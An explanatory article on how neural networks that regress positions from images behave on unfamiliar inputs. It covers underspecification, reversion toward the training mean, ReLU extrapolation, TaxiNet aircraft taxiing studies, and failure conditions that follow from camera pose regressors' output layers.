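# How neural networks that read positions from images behave on unfamiliar inputs, and how to find where they fail

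## What a position regressor learns, and what it means for it to fail

A position regressor is a neural network that takes an image and outputs continuous numbers describing where something is, such as the coordinates of an object, the distance to an obstacle, or the place and heading of the camera itself. Robots, drones and experimental aircraft use such networks to steer. The network learns a rule for turning pixels into these numbers from example images with known positions, but the examples usually fit more than one rule. Rules that give the same outputs on every example can give different outputs on other images, so a network with an excellent test score may be wrong by metres in a scene that looks ordinary to a person.

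### Training and measuring error

Training starts from labelled pairs. Each pair holds an image x and the true position y, which may come from a measuring instrument or from the simulator that rendered the image. The network is a function f with many adjustable numbers, its weights. For N pairs, the usual quantity to minimise (the loss) is the mean squared error:

L(f) = (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

An optimisation procedure changes the weights in small steps that lower L. Because L uses squared errors, one error of 2 m adds as much to it as four errors of 1 m, so the largest errors affect the weight changes most.

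Engineers then test the network on held-out pairs, which they set aside at random before training. They often report the mean absolute error, the average of |f(x) − y|, because it is in metres or degrees. This average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. It is 0.5 m if every output is off by half a metre, but also if one in twenty is off by 10 m and the rest are exact.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a held-out score as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee doesn't apply to any individual image, and it no longer holds once the images come from a different distribution.

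### Two rules that fit the same images

Suppose a camera looks horizontally from 1.5 m above a flat floor. Every training image shows one ball, 20 cm across, resting on the floor between 2 m and 10 m away. The distance can be computed from either of two image features, or cues. A more distant ball looks smaller, and the point where it meets the floor is higher in the image, closer to the horizon.

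*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) gives the geometry. Let Z be the distance to the ball and F the camera's focal length in pixels. A ball of true width H that is h pixels wide in the image is at distance Z = F·H/h. If the camera is at height Y and the ball's lowest point is y pixels below the middle of the image, then Z = F·Y/y. With F = 1,000, the size rule for these training images is Z = 200/h and the height rule is Z = 1,500/y. Both rules have zero training error. They also have zero held-out error, since the held-out images show the same ball on the same floor.

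The rules separate once the ball changes. In every row below the true distance is 5 m.

| Scene | Width h | Lowest point y | Size rule | Height rule | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm ball on the floor, as in training | 40 px | 300 px | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| 40 cm ball on the floor | 80 px | 300 px | 2.5 m | 5 m | 3.75 m |
| 20 cm ball, half a metre in the air | 40 px | 200 px | 5 m | 7.5 m | 6.25 m |
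| 40 cm ball, half a metre in the air | 80 px | 200 px | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 5 m |

The size rule depends on a known ball size, and the height rule depends on contact with a flat floor and a known camera position. Any weighted average of the two rules also fits the training images perfectly, so there are infinitely many candidates, including the one in the last column. The equal average gives the right answer for the large ball in the air because the two rules' errors cancel. A correct output on one odd image is therefore weak evidence about which rule a network follows.

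More images of the same kind do not help to choose between two rules that agree on all such images. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on any procedure that uses only training data to pick the true rule from two candidates. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the candidates over the training distribution, σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in the labels, and n the number of labelled examples. Either candidate could be the true one, and in the worse of these two cases the probability of a correct pick is at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the balls, ε is zero, so the limit is Φ(0) = 1/2 for any n, the same as guessing at random.

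Small variations in the data change this. If the training balls differed slightly in size, so that the two rules disagreed by 1 cm on average, and the labels had 5 cm of noise, then 100 images would raise the limit to 84% and 10,000 to almost 100%. These are the best results the data permit, and ordinary training may not reach them.

Aguilar and colleagues also trained a network without images, to reproduce sin x for x between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% inside that interval and 155.9% between π and 3π. When the same architecture was given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, its error was 0.3% in both intervals. This is an easy case, since the new inputs practically contain the answer, but the two networks could not be told apart by their errors inside the training interval.

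Which of several equally well-fitting rules a network learns depends partly on the architecture and training procedure, and partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many networks with equivalent held-out scores. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that networks from the same pipeline could behave quite differently on specially designed tests, even when they differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights).

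They distinguish this from failures in which the misleading cue really does improve the held-out score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. In that case, every well-trained network should have much the same defect. With the balls, two training runs could produce networks that use different rules, so testing one would provide little information about the other. Real networks do come to rely on particular cues. For example, van Dijk and de Croon found that one depth network for road scenes relied mainly on vertical position in the image.

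### What the output should follow and what it should ignore

A factor of variation is a property of a scene that can change independently of the others, such as an object's horizontal position, its size, the lighting or the background. An output is invariant to a factor if it stays the same when the factor changes, and equivariant if it changes by the corresponding amount. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) give an example of both in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. When an object slides across an image, its predicted location should shift by the same amount and its predicted class should stay the same.

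A position regressor f takes an image x = g(y, z), where y is the position, z is everything else in the scene, and g is the process that forms the image. The ideal network satisfies f(g(y, z)) = y for every y and z, so its output changes with the position but not with colour, texture, lighting, weather or background.

These requirements concern the scene and can't be translated into a list of pixel features to use or discard. In the toy case, the output should change when the ball's image shrinks because the ball moved away, but not when it shrinks because someone swapped in a smaller ball. "The corresponding amount" also depends on geometry. The ball's lowest point rises by 150 pixels in the image when the ball moves from 5 m to 10 m, but by only 75 when it moves from 10 m to 20 m.

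Sometimes the image does not contain enough information for any network to determine an object's position. For example, a 20 cm ball held one metre off the floor at 5 m has the same outline, at the same place in the image, as a 40 cm ball held half a metre off the floor at 10 m. Without shadows or some other clue, no amount of training will enable a network to distinguish the two distances.

### Three kinds of shift

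A distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of an out-of-distribution input. Statisticians call a shift covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation from input to label stays the same, and label shift when the distribution of labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For a position regressor, it is more practical to ask what has changed in the scene.

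The position may lie outside the training range, as when the ball rolls to 15 m but the training images stop at 10 m. It may also fall in a gap within that range. An engineer can spot this shift by checking the training labels, which list the positions.

The appearance may change while the position stays familiar. For example, the ball may be at 5 m, but on a carpet, at dusk or seen through a dirty lens. Nobody can list all these changes in advance.

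An input may also combine familiar values in a new way. Suppose the training set contains small balls that are always near and large balls that are always far. A small ball far away has a familiar size and a familiar distance, so checking each factor separately reveals nothing unusual. Schott and colleagues note that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors with five values each give almost ten million combinations, so most training sets leave most of them out.

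### When an output counts as a failure

If a ball is at 5 m and the network outputs 5.02 m, the error rarely matters. An output f(x) therefore counts as a failure only when its error, |f(x) − y|, exceeds a chosen tolerance τ, where y is the true position. A failure condition is a description of inputs on which the error exceeds τ, and one that can be checked in advance or at run time.

If the ball is 22 cm wide instead of 20 cm, the size rule underestimates every distance by one eleventh. With a tolerance of half a metre, the error is too large once the ball is more than 5.5 m away. "Balls of 22 cm beyond 5.5 m" is therefore a failure condition. "Balls of the wrong size" is too loose, because the rule's answer for the same ball at 3 m is acceptable.

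An unfamiliar input, a wrong output and a failure of the larger system don't always occur together. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish between a shift in the data, the domain in which a particular model is competent, and the reliability of the whole robot. A 40 cm ball on the floor is unfamiliar, yet the height rule places it correctly. A network can also be wrong on a rare image from its own training distribution because it had few examples of that kind. A wrong output may also do no harm. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, observe that the same prediction error is far more dangerous when a drone is flying fast beside a wall than when it is in an empty hallway.

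### TaxiNet

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system for taxiing aircraft, for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. Cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, in metres. Heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centre line, in degrees. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which treats a similar system, measures cross-track error from the nose wheel.

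Both "errors" are deviations of the aircraft, so a perfect network outputs a cross-track error of 3 m whenever the aircraft is 3 m off the line. The network's own mistake is the difference between its estimate and the true deviation.

A conventional controller converts the two estimates into steering. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) analyses a version in which the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated cross-track error and θ is the estimated heading error. Mistakes in p and θ with opposite signs can cancel, so the steering can be correct even when both estimates are wrong. Mistakes with the same sign add up, and the resulting steering error changes where the aircraft takes its next image.

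The three questions therefore need separate evidence. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. Fremont and colleagues searched in a flight simulator for runs that broke a version of this requirement, then repeated those runs using the true deviations instead of the network's estimates. Every repeated run passed, which showed that the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

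*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses separate tolerances for the network and the aircraft. An estimate counts as misbehaviour when it is off by more than 1.0 m or 5°. The system fails when the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centre line or turned more than 35° from it. On 11,108 images, the network had mean absolute errors of 1.185 m and 7.86°, both above the tolerance for a single estimate. To calculate whether such a network would take the aircraft off the taxiway, one must also include the controller and the order in which the errors occur.

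Figures from different TaxiNet studies should not be combined, because several quite different networks share the name or perform the same task. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) uses a large network from industrial partners. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer built a tiny one for *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), partly so that verification software could analyse it quickly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a classifier that chooses among coarse position classes instead of a regressor.

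| Source | Input image | Network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360 × 200, colour | 24 layers | two continuous estimates |
| *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* | 360 × 200, colour | about 100 layers, over two million parameters | two continuous estimates |
| Julian and colleagues | 8 × 16, greyscale | 3 hidden layers, 32 activation units | two continuous estimates, merged into a rudder command |
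| *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* | 240 × 320, colour | MobileNetV2, a compact standard network | 5 cross-track classes and 3 heading classes |

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses a small version, called TinyTaxiNet, as a test case. Julian and colleagues report that, with their tiny network, the aircraft was an average of 0.287 m from the centre line after 20 seconds of simulated taxiing. This can't be compared directly with the 1.185 m reported for the 24-layer network, which is how far that network's estimates were from the truth.

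## What the network outputs when the true position lies outside its training range

If the training images stop at 10 m and a ball rolls to 15 m, the network still outputs a number for its position. Experiments with image networks mostly find that this number stays within the training range, closer to the middle of that range than the true position is. A well-known theorem about simpler networks suggests that the output would instead keep growing in a straight line. The experiments and the theorem concern different ways that inputs can fall outside the training data, and neither gives an engineer reason to trust the output at 15 m.

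### Testing networks on values missing from training

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 networks to recover the factors of variation behind an image, then tested them on factor values left out of training. They used four sets of small images. In each set, a few known factors determine the image, and every combination of their values occurs.

| Image set | Content | Images | Values left out in the extrapolation test |
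|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | white shapes on black | 737,280 | top 7 of 32 horizontal and of 32 vertical positions, top 8 of 40 orientations, two largest sizes |
| Shapes3D | a rendered object in a room | 480,000 | top 2 of 10 values for each of three colours, top 2 of 8 sizes, top 3 of 15 camera angles |
| MPI3D | photographs of an object on a robotic finger | 1,036,800 | top 4 of 40 positions on each of two axes, top value of height, object colour and background colour |
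| CelebGlow | computer-generated faces | 216,000 | top 2 of 6 levels of smiling, blondness and age |

They split each dataset in four ways, each time using about 30% of the images for training. A random split serves as the baseline. In the composition split, every factor value occurs in training, but some combinations do not. The interpolation split removes values from inside the range, so a dSprites network sees horizontal positions 1 and 3 but never 2. The extrapolation split removes the top of the range, so the training shapes lie at positions 0 to 24, and positions 25 to 31 appear only in the test set. An image goes into the test set if any of its factors has a left-out value, so many test images show a familiar position with, for example, an unfamiliar size.

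Ten of the 17 approaches were networks trained from scratch on labelled images, some with pixel coordinates or equivariance to rotation built in. Three more were networks trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on the new task. The other four first learned a compact description of the images with little or no labelling, and a small network then predicted the factors from that description.

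The score for factor j is

R²ⱼ = 1 − MSEⱼ / σⱼ²

where MSEⱼ is the mean squared error on the test images and σⱼ² is the factor's variance over the whole image set. A perfect network scores 1. A network whose squared error is as large as the factor's own variance scores 0, and scores can be negative. The results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained from scratch were:

| Image set | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
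|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Shapes3D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| CelebGlow | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| MPI3D | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The dSprites baseline is below 1 because some of its labels are ambiguous. For example, a square turned by 90° looks the same as before. When Schott and colleagues limited rotations to less than 90°, the random score rose to 1.00, but the extrapolation score was still only 0.69.

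The apparent success at composition and interpolation on Shapes3D has little relevance to position, because the object always sits in the same place and half of the factors are colours. Schott and colleagues suspect that a network can read these colours from fixed spots in the image. In MPI3D, the network must first find the finger. A rendered version of MPI3D gave similar scores, so real photographs do not explain the drop. Changing the training length, network depth or regularisation strength did not improve a convolutional network's extrapolation on that set either.

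A network that ignored the image and always output the training mean would score about −0.3 on MPI3D's extrapolation test. This score is calculated from the split and averaged over the seven factors. The fully connected network did no better, scoring −0.38. ResNet-50 did better, partly because most factors in most test images still had familiar values.

### Which outputs go wrong, and in which direction

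An average over all factors doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so Schott and colleagues ran a second test in which exactly one factor lay outside its training range, and scored each output separately. The score for that factor fell sharply, while the scores for the other factors stayed close to the random baseline but varied more between networks. When a shape is farther right than any in training, such a network therefore tends to output the wrong horizontal position but a nearly correct vertical position and size. An engineer who can check only the vertical output learns little about whether the horizontal one is correct.

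Different networks also made similar errors. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the outputs of any two models for out-of-range factors had a correlation of at least 0.57, even across architectures and random seeds. Their correlations with the true values were −0.48 or lower. CelebGlow was a partial exception, since some models there had a low positive correlation with the true values. D'Amour and colleagues had found that networks from a single training pipeline can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but here even networks with different architectures gave similar wrong outputs. Agreement among several networks is therefore weak evidence that their outputs for an out-of-range position are correct.

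To describe the direction of the errors, Schott and colleagues computed a ratio of distances:

r = |f(x)ⱼ − ȳⱼ| / |yⱼ − ȳⱼ|

Here f(x)ⱼ is the network's output for factor j, yⱼ is the true value and ȳⱼ is the training mean. Suppose the training positions are spread evenly from 0 to 60, so that their mean is 30, and the object is at 90. Four possible outputs give these ratios:

| Output | Distance from the mean | Ratio r |
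|---|---|---|
| 90, the true position | 60 | 1 |
| 60, the edge of the training range | 30 | 0.5 |
| 30, the training mean | 0 | 0 |
| −30, as far off on the wrong side | 60 | 1 |

Nearly all the ratios that Schott and colleagues measured lay between 0 and 1. They concluded that networks regress towards the training mean instead of extrapolating. The ratio alone doesn't show this, because an output that stops at the edge of the training range also gives a ratio below 1. The negative correlations also suggest that outputs move back towards the mean, since an output stuck at the edge would not fall as the true value rises.

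Some networks did not fall back at all. One that processed each pixel together with its coordinates scored −4.2 on the MPI3D extrapolation test, far worse than the −0.3 for always outputting the mean. Its score varied widely between training runs.

### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that falling back is a general tendency of networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. They compare a network's output with the best single answer it could give without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

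c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(c, yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss for one example. For squared error, c* is the mean of the training labels. Some networks output a standard deviation as well as a mean, and train with a loss called the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which penalises a narrow standard deviation around a wrong mean. Their constant is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each class.

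Kang and colleagues tested the idea with these three losses on eight datasets. The shifts included noise and blur on photographs, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's score runs from 0.5, when it cannot tell the two apart, to 1. As the score rose, the network's outputs generally moved closer to the constant.

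None of these tasks involved estimating an object's position. Only UTKFace, a set of faces labelled with age, and a dataset of skin images had continuous labels. The networks trained with squared error predicted the reward for choosing each possible class. The results are therefore indirect evidence about position regressors, though Schott and colleagues' ratios are consistent with them.

Kang and colleagues explain the tendency by following an image through the layers. A layer receives a list of numbers φ(x), the features that earlier layers computed from the image. It multiplies them by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed list of numbers b (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function σ. If g stands for all the layers after it, the output is

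f(x) = g(σ(Wφ(x) + b))

Only Wφ(x) depends on the image. In a trained network, the features of familiar images lie mostly along the few directions that W preserves best. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly along other directions, so multiplying by W removes more of them. This loss accumulates across layers, and in the later layers Wφ(x) is small compared with its size for familiar images.

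As Wφ(x) approaches zero, the output approaches g(σ(b)), which is the same for every image. Kang and colleagues computed this value at a late layer of their trained networks and found that it closely matched the optimal constant solution. For example, suppose the final layer outputs 30 plus a signal from the image, so an object at 50 normally produces a signal of 20. If blur reduces that signal to a quarter of its strength, the output is 35.

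They measured the shrinking features in small networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and found the same trend in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The trend appeared with and without normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside a network. Their mathematical proof covers only simplified ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, so it doesn't establish the effect for regression.

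They also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes computed to mislead the network, produced larger features than normal digits and outputs farther from the constant. Impulse noise, which adds scattered bright and dark pixels, had a similar effect on the network that estimated age from faces. More noise led to higher estimated ages, possibly because the network responded to uneven texture as it did to wrinkles. Blurring the same faces, however, moved the outputs towards the constant. A position regressor could fail in the same way as the age network did with noise if an unfamiliar scene contained a strong version of its cue, such as a dark seam in the floor that resembles the bottom edge of an object.

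It is also unclear whether shrinking features explain what Schott and colleagues saw. If an out-of-range position shrank all the late features, the outputs for size and colour should fall back too, yet those stayed accurate. The explanation therefore requires that only the features carrying position shrink, which neither group tested.

### When falling back is cautious

Falling back towards the mean training position can limit the error on an unfamiliar image. If the training positions are spread evenly from 0 to 60, the network falls back towards 30, and the standard deviation of the positions is 60/√12, or 17.3. Suppose an object appears in fog so dense that the network outputs 30, and the object is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60. The average error is then 15, and no error exceeds 30. A network that also outputs a standard deviation would output 17.3, which correctly describes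 how widely the object's possible positions are spread.

If the object is at 90, complete reversion still gives 30 with a standard deviation of 17.3. The error is 60, or about 3.5 standard deviations. Under the normal distribution that the network outputs, a deviation at least that large would occur about once in 1,900 cases. The range within two standard deviations of 30 runs from about −5 to 65, which includes every training position but not the true position. At 120, the error would be 90 and the stated uncertainty would be the same.

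Fog changes the images but not the positions, whereas an object at 90 has a label that never occurred in training. Kang and colleagues assume little label shift in their hypothesis, and they note that their measure of distance from the constant is informative only when the datasets have roughly the same distribution of labels. The constant is a cautious answer because it sits in the middle of the training labels, so it is no longer cautious when the true positions lie elsewhere.

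An output of 30 is also hard to catch. A check that rejects positions outside 0 to 60 would stop an output of 140 but accept 30. The consequences depend on what the mean position represents. If a network like TaxiNet were trained on images spread evenly on both sides of the centre line, its constant output would be close to 0 m and 0°, and the controller described earlier would steer straight ahead. An aircraft that had drifted beyond the training range would receive the same command as one exactly on the line.

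Kang and colleagues show that a designer can sometimes choose a safer constant. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes, or for abstaining. A correct name earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. The constant was therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, whose training never rewarded abstaining, almost never abstained. A position regressor trained on squared error cannot abstain, and its constant is another position, which the system treats like any other.

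### Why theory predicts straight lines instead

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Their units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take any direction v in the input space and multiply it by a growing number t. The points tv form a ray from the origin. Far enough along the ray, a further step of size h changes the output by a fixed amount per unit:

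f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥ·h as t → ∞

The slope βᵥ depends on the training data and the direction. A ReLU network consists of a finite number of linear pieces, so its output must eventually become straight. Xu and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks of unlimited width trained on squared error in infinitesimally small steps, the slope is within ε of its final value by the time t reaches order 1/ε. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

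Such a network will extrapolate incorrectly if the target function keeps curving, as a square or a cosine does. It can extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input fixed during training or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors grew much larger.

The theorem applies to ReLU, and the behaviour of networks with other activation functions is hard to guess. A single unit with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side and grows on the other. But Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a whole GELU network diverged on both sides. Normalisation layers may also affect the output outside the training range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) makes the claim in its title about layer normalisation, which many image networks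 contain.

### An object that moves does not follow a ray

An image of 64 × 64 pixels is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, one for each pixel. The origin is an all-black image. Moving outward along a ray from the origin multiplies every pixel by the same number, which makes the picture brighter. For a network that takes such images, the theorem describes what happens as the brightness increases without limit, but a real camera reaches its maximum pixel value long before that.

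Sliding an object across the image is a different kind of change, because the position label can keep increasing while the image stays the same distance from the origin. Suppose a white shape covers 100 pixels on a black background, with white equal to 1 and black to 0. The image is √100 = 10 from the origin wherever the shape is. Once the shape no longer overlaps its old place, the old and new images are √200, or about 14.1, apart, whether the shape has moved 20 pixels or 40. Even if the label goes from 60 to 90 or 120, the image is never more than about 14.1 from a training image of the same shape.

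We therefore can't use the linear growth that Xu and colleagues describe to predict the output for an object at 90. The same network's output could return to the mean when the object moves outside the training range, yet grow linearly as the image gets brighter.

A control experiment by Schott and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave the small readout network the true factor values instead of images, so it only had to reproduce the numbers it received, even when a position was larger than any in training. The readout scored above 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation. This kind of network can extend a straight line beyond its training range when it receives the position as a number, so the difficulty must come from extracting that number from the pixels.

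### Conditions under which shifts do extrapolate

Some networks learn to move objects correctly far outside their training data. In *Learning Canonical Transformations*, Dulberg and Cohen (2020) trained a convolutional network to take an image of a shape and output the same image with the shape two pixels farther right. The training images were 64 × 64 pixels and showed irregular polygons with a radius of at most 7 pixels, centred horizontally between pixels 20 and 25. Dulberg and Cohen tested the network on hollow shapes with a radius of up to 50 pixels in a 512 × 512 image.

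The result depended on how many different shapes the network had seen in training. The training sets contained 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 shapes, or an unlimited supply of new ones. With the unlimited supply, the network moved the large hollow shapes almost perfectly and remained accurate after 50 rounds in which each output became the next input. With fewer shapes, training on repeated shifts partly made up for the lack of variety. A network trained on 500 shapes with up to nine repeated shifts at a time reached an accuracy of 0.90 after 50 rounds, compared with 0.84 for one trained on 10,000 shapes with single shifts.

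With the same method, rotation did not carry over to very different shapes or a larger image. Dulberg and Cohen suspect the architecture is the reason. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every place in the image, so a network that has learned to move pixels two places to the right can do so anywhere. No single rule of this kind can rotate an image, because pixels far from the centre must move farther than those close to it.

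This is good evidence that training on varied shapes can help a network learn a movement independently of the objects that move. It is weaker evidence about position regressors, because the output was an image. A position regressor must also convert a location in the image into a number, and beyond the training range that number is larger than any it had to produce in training.

### Tests with pretrained vision models

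If a network has already been trained on millions of varied images, those images may include similar positions. In Schott and colleagues' experiments, earlier training on the larger ImageNet-21k collection raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on MPI3D from 0.22 to 0.54. It made little difference on CelebGlow, and the average score on Shapes3D was lower. These results came from adjusting all of the network's weights for the new task. Training only a new final layer gave consistently worse results.

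Two papers test newer pretrained models on dSprites and MPI3D, but both concern new combinations of familiar values. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) left out half of the combinations of two factors and found that pretrained encoders, the networks that turn an image into features, gave better estimates of the factors than the same architectures with random weights. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) found that DINOv3 and two image–text models represent different factors along nearly perpendicular directions. This arrangement could help when a small ball appears far away for the first time, but it doesn't show what happens when a ball is farther away than any in the training set.

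Ding (2026) tests this more directly in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, which concerns the direction from which a camera views two objects. Ding rendered 48 scenes, each with a red and a blue sphere, and adjusted the camera so that the centres of the spheres always fell on the same two pixels. This left perspective, apparent size, shading and shadows as the cues to direction. Eight pretrained models with fixed weights, including DINOv2, CLIP and several image generators, turned each picture into features. Ding then trained a linear readout to predict the viewing direction from these features, using cameras on six circular paths.

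For comparison, Ding trained a small network on measurements of the objects' outlines and shadows. On the training paths, it was as accurate as the readouts from the pretrained models. At camera positions far from all the training cameras, its error rose to 63°, compared with 90° for random guessing. The readouts from seven of the eight pretrained models had errors of 6° to 8° at those positions, and the readout from the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3, had an error of 22°.

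This result is much better than Schott and colleagues', but the task was easier in two ways. First, Ding notes that the positions were new only to the readout, and that the models may well have seen similar views during their original training. Second, the training cameras also reached the far side of the spheres, though only at short range, so mostly the combination of direction and distance was new. The readout did not have to output a value beyond its training labels, whereas a network must do so for an object at 90.

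Whether extrapolation succeeded also depended on the objects. It failed for shapes whose visible cues changed with the camera's height. With scans of real household objects, the features encoded direction differently for each pair of objects, instead of in one form common to all scenes.

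## Failure conditions that follow from the training positions and the output layer

Schott and colleagues found failures by leaving positions out of training and then testing on them. An engineer can predict some failures without testing, from the training positions and the arithmetic of the network's last layer. The best-studied example is camera pose regression. A network is trained on photographs of one place, such as a room or a street, for which the camera's pose (its position and orientation) is known. It then outputs the camera's pose for a new photograph of that place.

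PoseNet was the first network to regress camera pose directly from an image, and many variants followed. *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression* (Sattler, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes all of them with one model.

### Every output is a weighted sum of base poses

The model has three stages. The first extracts features from an image I, and the second turns those features into a list of n numbers, α₁ to αₙ. The third is the network's last layer, which is linear. It multiplies the list by a matrix P and adds a bias b:

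L(I) = b + α₁(I)·P₁ + … + αₙ(I)·Pₙ

Here Pⱼ is column j of the matrix. Each column has a position part cⱼ and an orientation part, and so does the bias. The estimated camera position is therefore

ĉ(I) = c_b + α₁(I)·c₁ + … + αₙ(I)·cₙ

After training, the columns are the same for every image, and only the weights αⱼ depend on the image. Sattler and colleagues call the columns base poses. They call the position parts base translations because they are small steps the network adds up, not places in the scene.

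Under this formula, the network can only output positions reachable from c_b by adding multiples of the base translations, whatever the image shows. Most of these networks also apply a ReLU just before the last layer, so the weights can't be negative. For example, such a network with a bias of (0, 0) and base translations (1, 0) and (1, 1) can't output (0, 1), because that would require a weight of −1 for (1, 0).

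### Training cameras on a line

Suppose someone takes all the training photographs while walking in a straight line. Every training position then has the form o + δd, where o is a point on the line, d is the line's direction and δ is the distance walked. One way to fit these positions is to place the bias on the line, so that c_b = o + k_b·d, and to make every base translation parallel to it, so that cⱼ = kⱼ·d. The output for any image is then

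ĉ(I) = o + (k_b + α₁(I)·k₁ + … + αₙ(I)·kₙ)·d

The predicted position is always a point on the line, whatever the weights are. If a camera is 2 m to the side of the line, the prediction is therefore wrong by at least 2 m, and by more if the network also misjudges the distance along the line. With a tolerance of 1 m, an engineer can list "more than 1 m from the training line" as a failure condition before taking any test photographs.

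Training can also end in a solution where some base translations point away from the line, as long as their sideways parts cancel in every training image. The training loss is zero in both cases, so minimizing it doesn't favor a network that would respond correctly to a sideways step.

The same algebra applies to any labels that lie on a line, even if they don't describe a path through space. TaxiNet outputs a cross-track error p and a heading error θ. If the aircraft in every training image were turned back towards the centre line by 2° for each metre of deviation, the labels would all satisfy θ = −2p. A network can fit these labels with an output layer whose bias is zero and whose weight columns are all parallel to (1, −2). It will then output θ = −2p for every image.

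When the aircraft is 3 m off the centre line and parallel to it, the correct outputs are 3 m and 0°, for which the controller described earlier would command a steering angle of −0.74 × 3 = −2.22°. If the network gets the 3 m right, it must output −6° for the heading. The command then becomes −2.22 + 2.64 = 0.42°, which steers the aircraft away from the line.

Neither 3 m nor 0° is unusual in this training set, so checking each label's range separately would miss the problem. Plotting the two labels against each other would reveal it. With more outputs, an engineer can compute the covariance matrix of the training labels. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue is near zero is a direction in which the labels hardly vary.

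### The escalator and the facade

Sattler and colleagues tested their prediction in two places. In the first, they recorded the training images while riding up an escalator and the test images while riding down in another lane, with the camera still facing upwards. In the second, they recorded the training images while walking parallel to a row of building facades and the test images from slightly farther away.

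The experiment compared PoseNet and a later network, MapNet, both trained on each scene, with Active Search. Active Search matches small, distinctive patches of the photograph to points in a 3D model of the scene, then calculates the camera pose from these matches without a pose regressor.

As the model predicts, MapNet placed most of its base translations along the training line, used the others mainly to account for camera shake, and put the test cameras on or near the line. Active Search worked well on both scenes with a 3D model built from the same training images.

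PoseNet's base translations were noisier and did not all lie on the line, so its last layer could output positions elsewhere. PoseNet still placed every test camera on the line because its earlier stages assigned the wrong weights to the base translations. Base translations that span the test positions are therefore necessary for correct outputs but not sufficient. An engineer who inspects the last layer can prove that a network will fail at some positions, but can't prove that it will succeed at the rest.

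Most cameras move more freely than this. If the training path covers all directions in a plane, the base translations usually cover them too. However, the weights depend on what the image shows, and only some base poses may receive weight in a given part of the scene. Sattler and colleagues therefore state a stricter necessary condition, that the base poses used in each part of the scene must span the test poses there.

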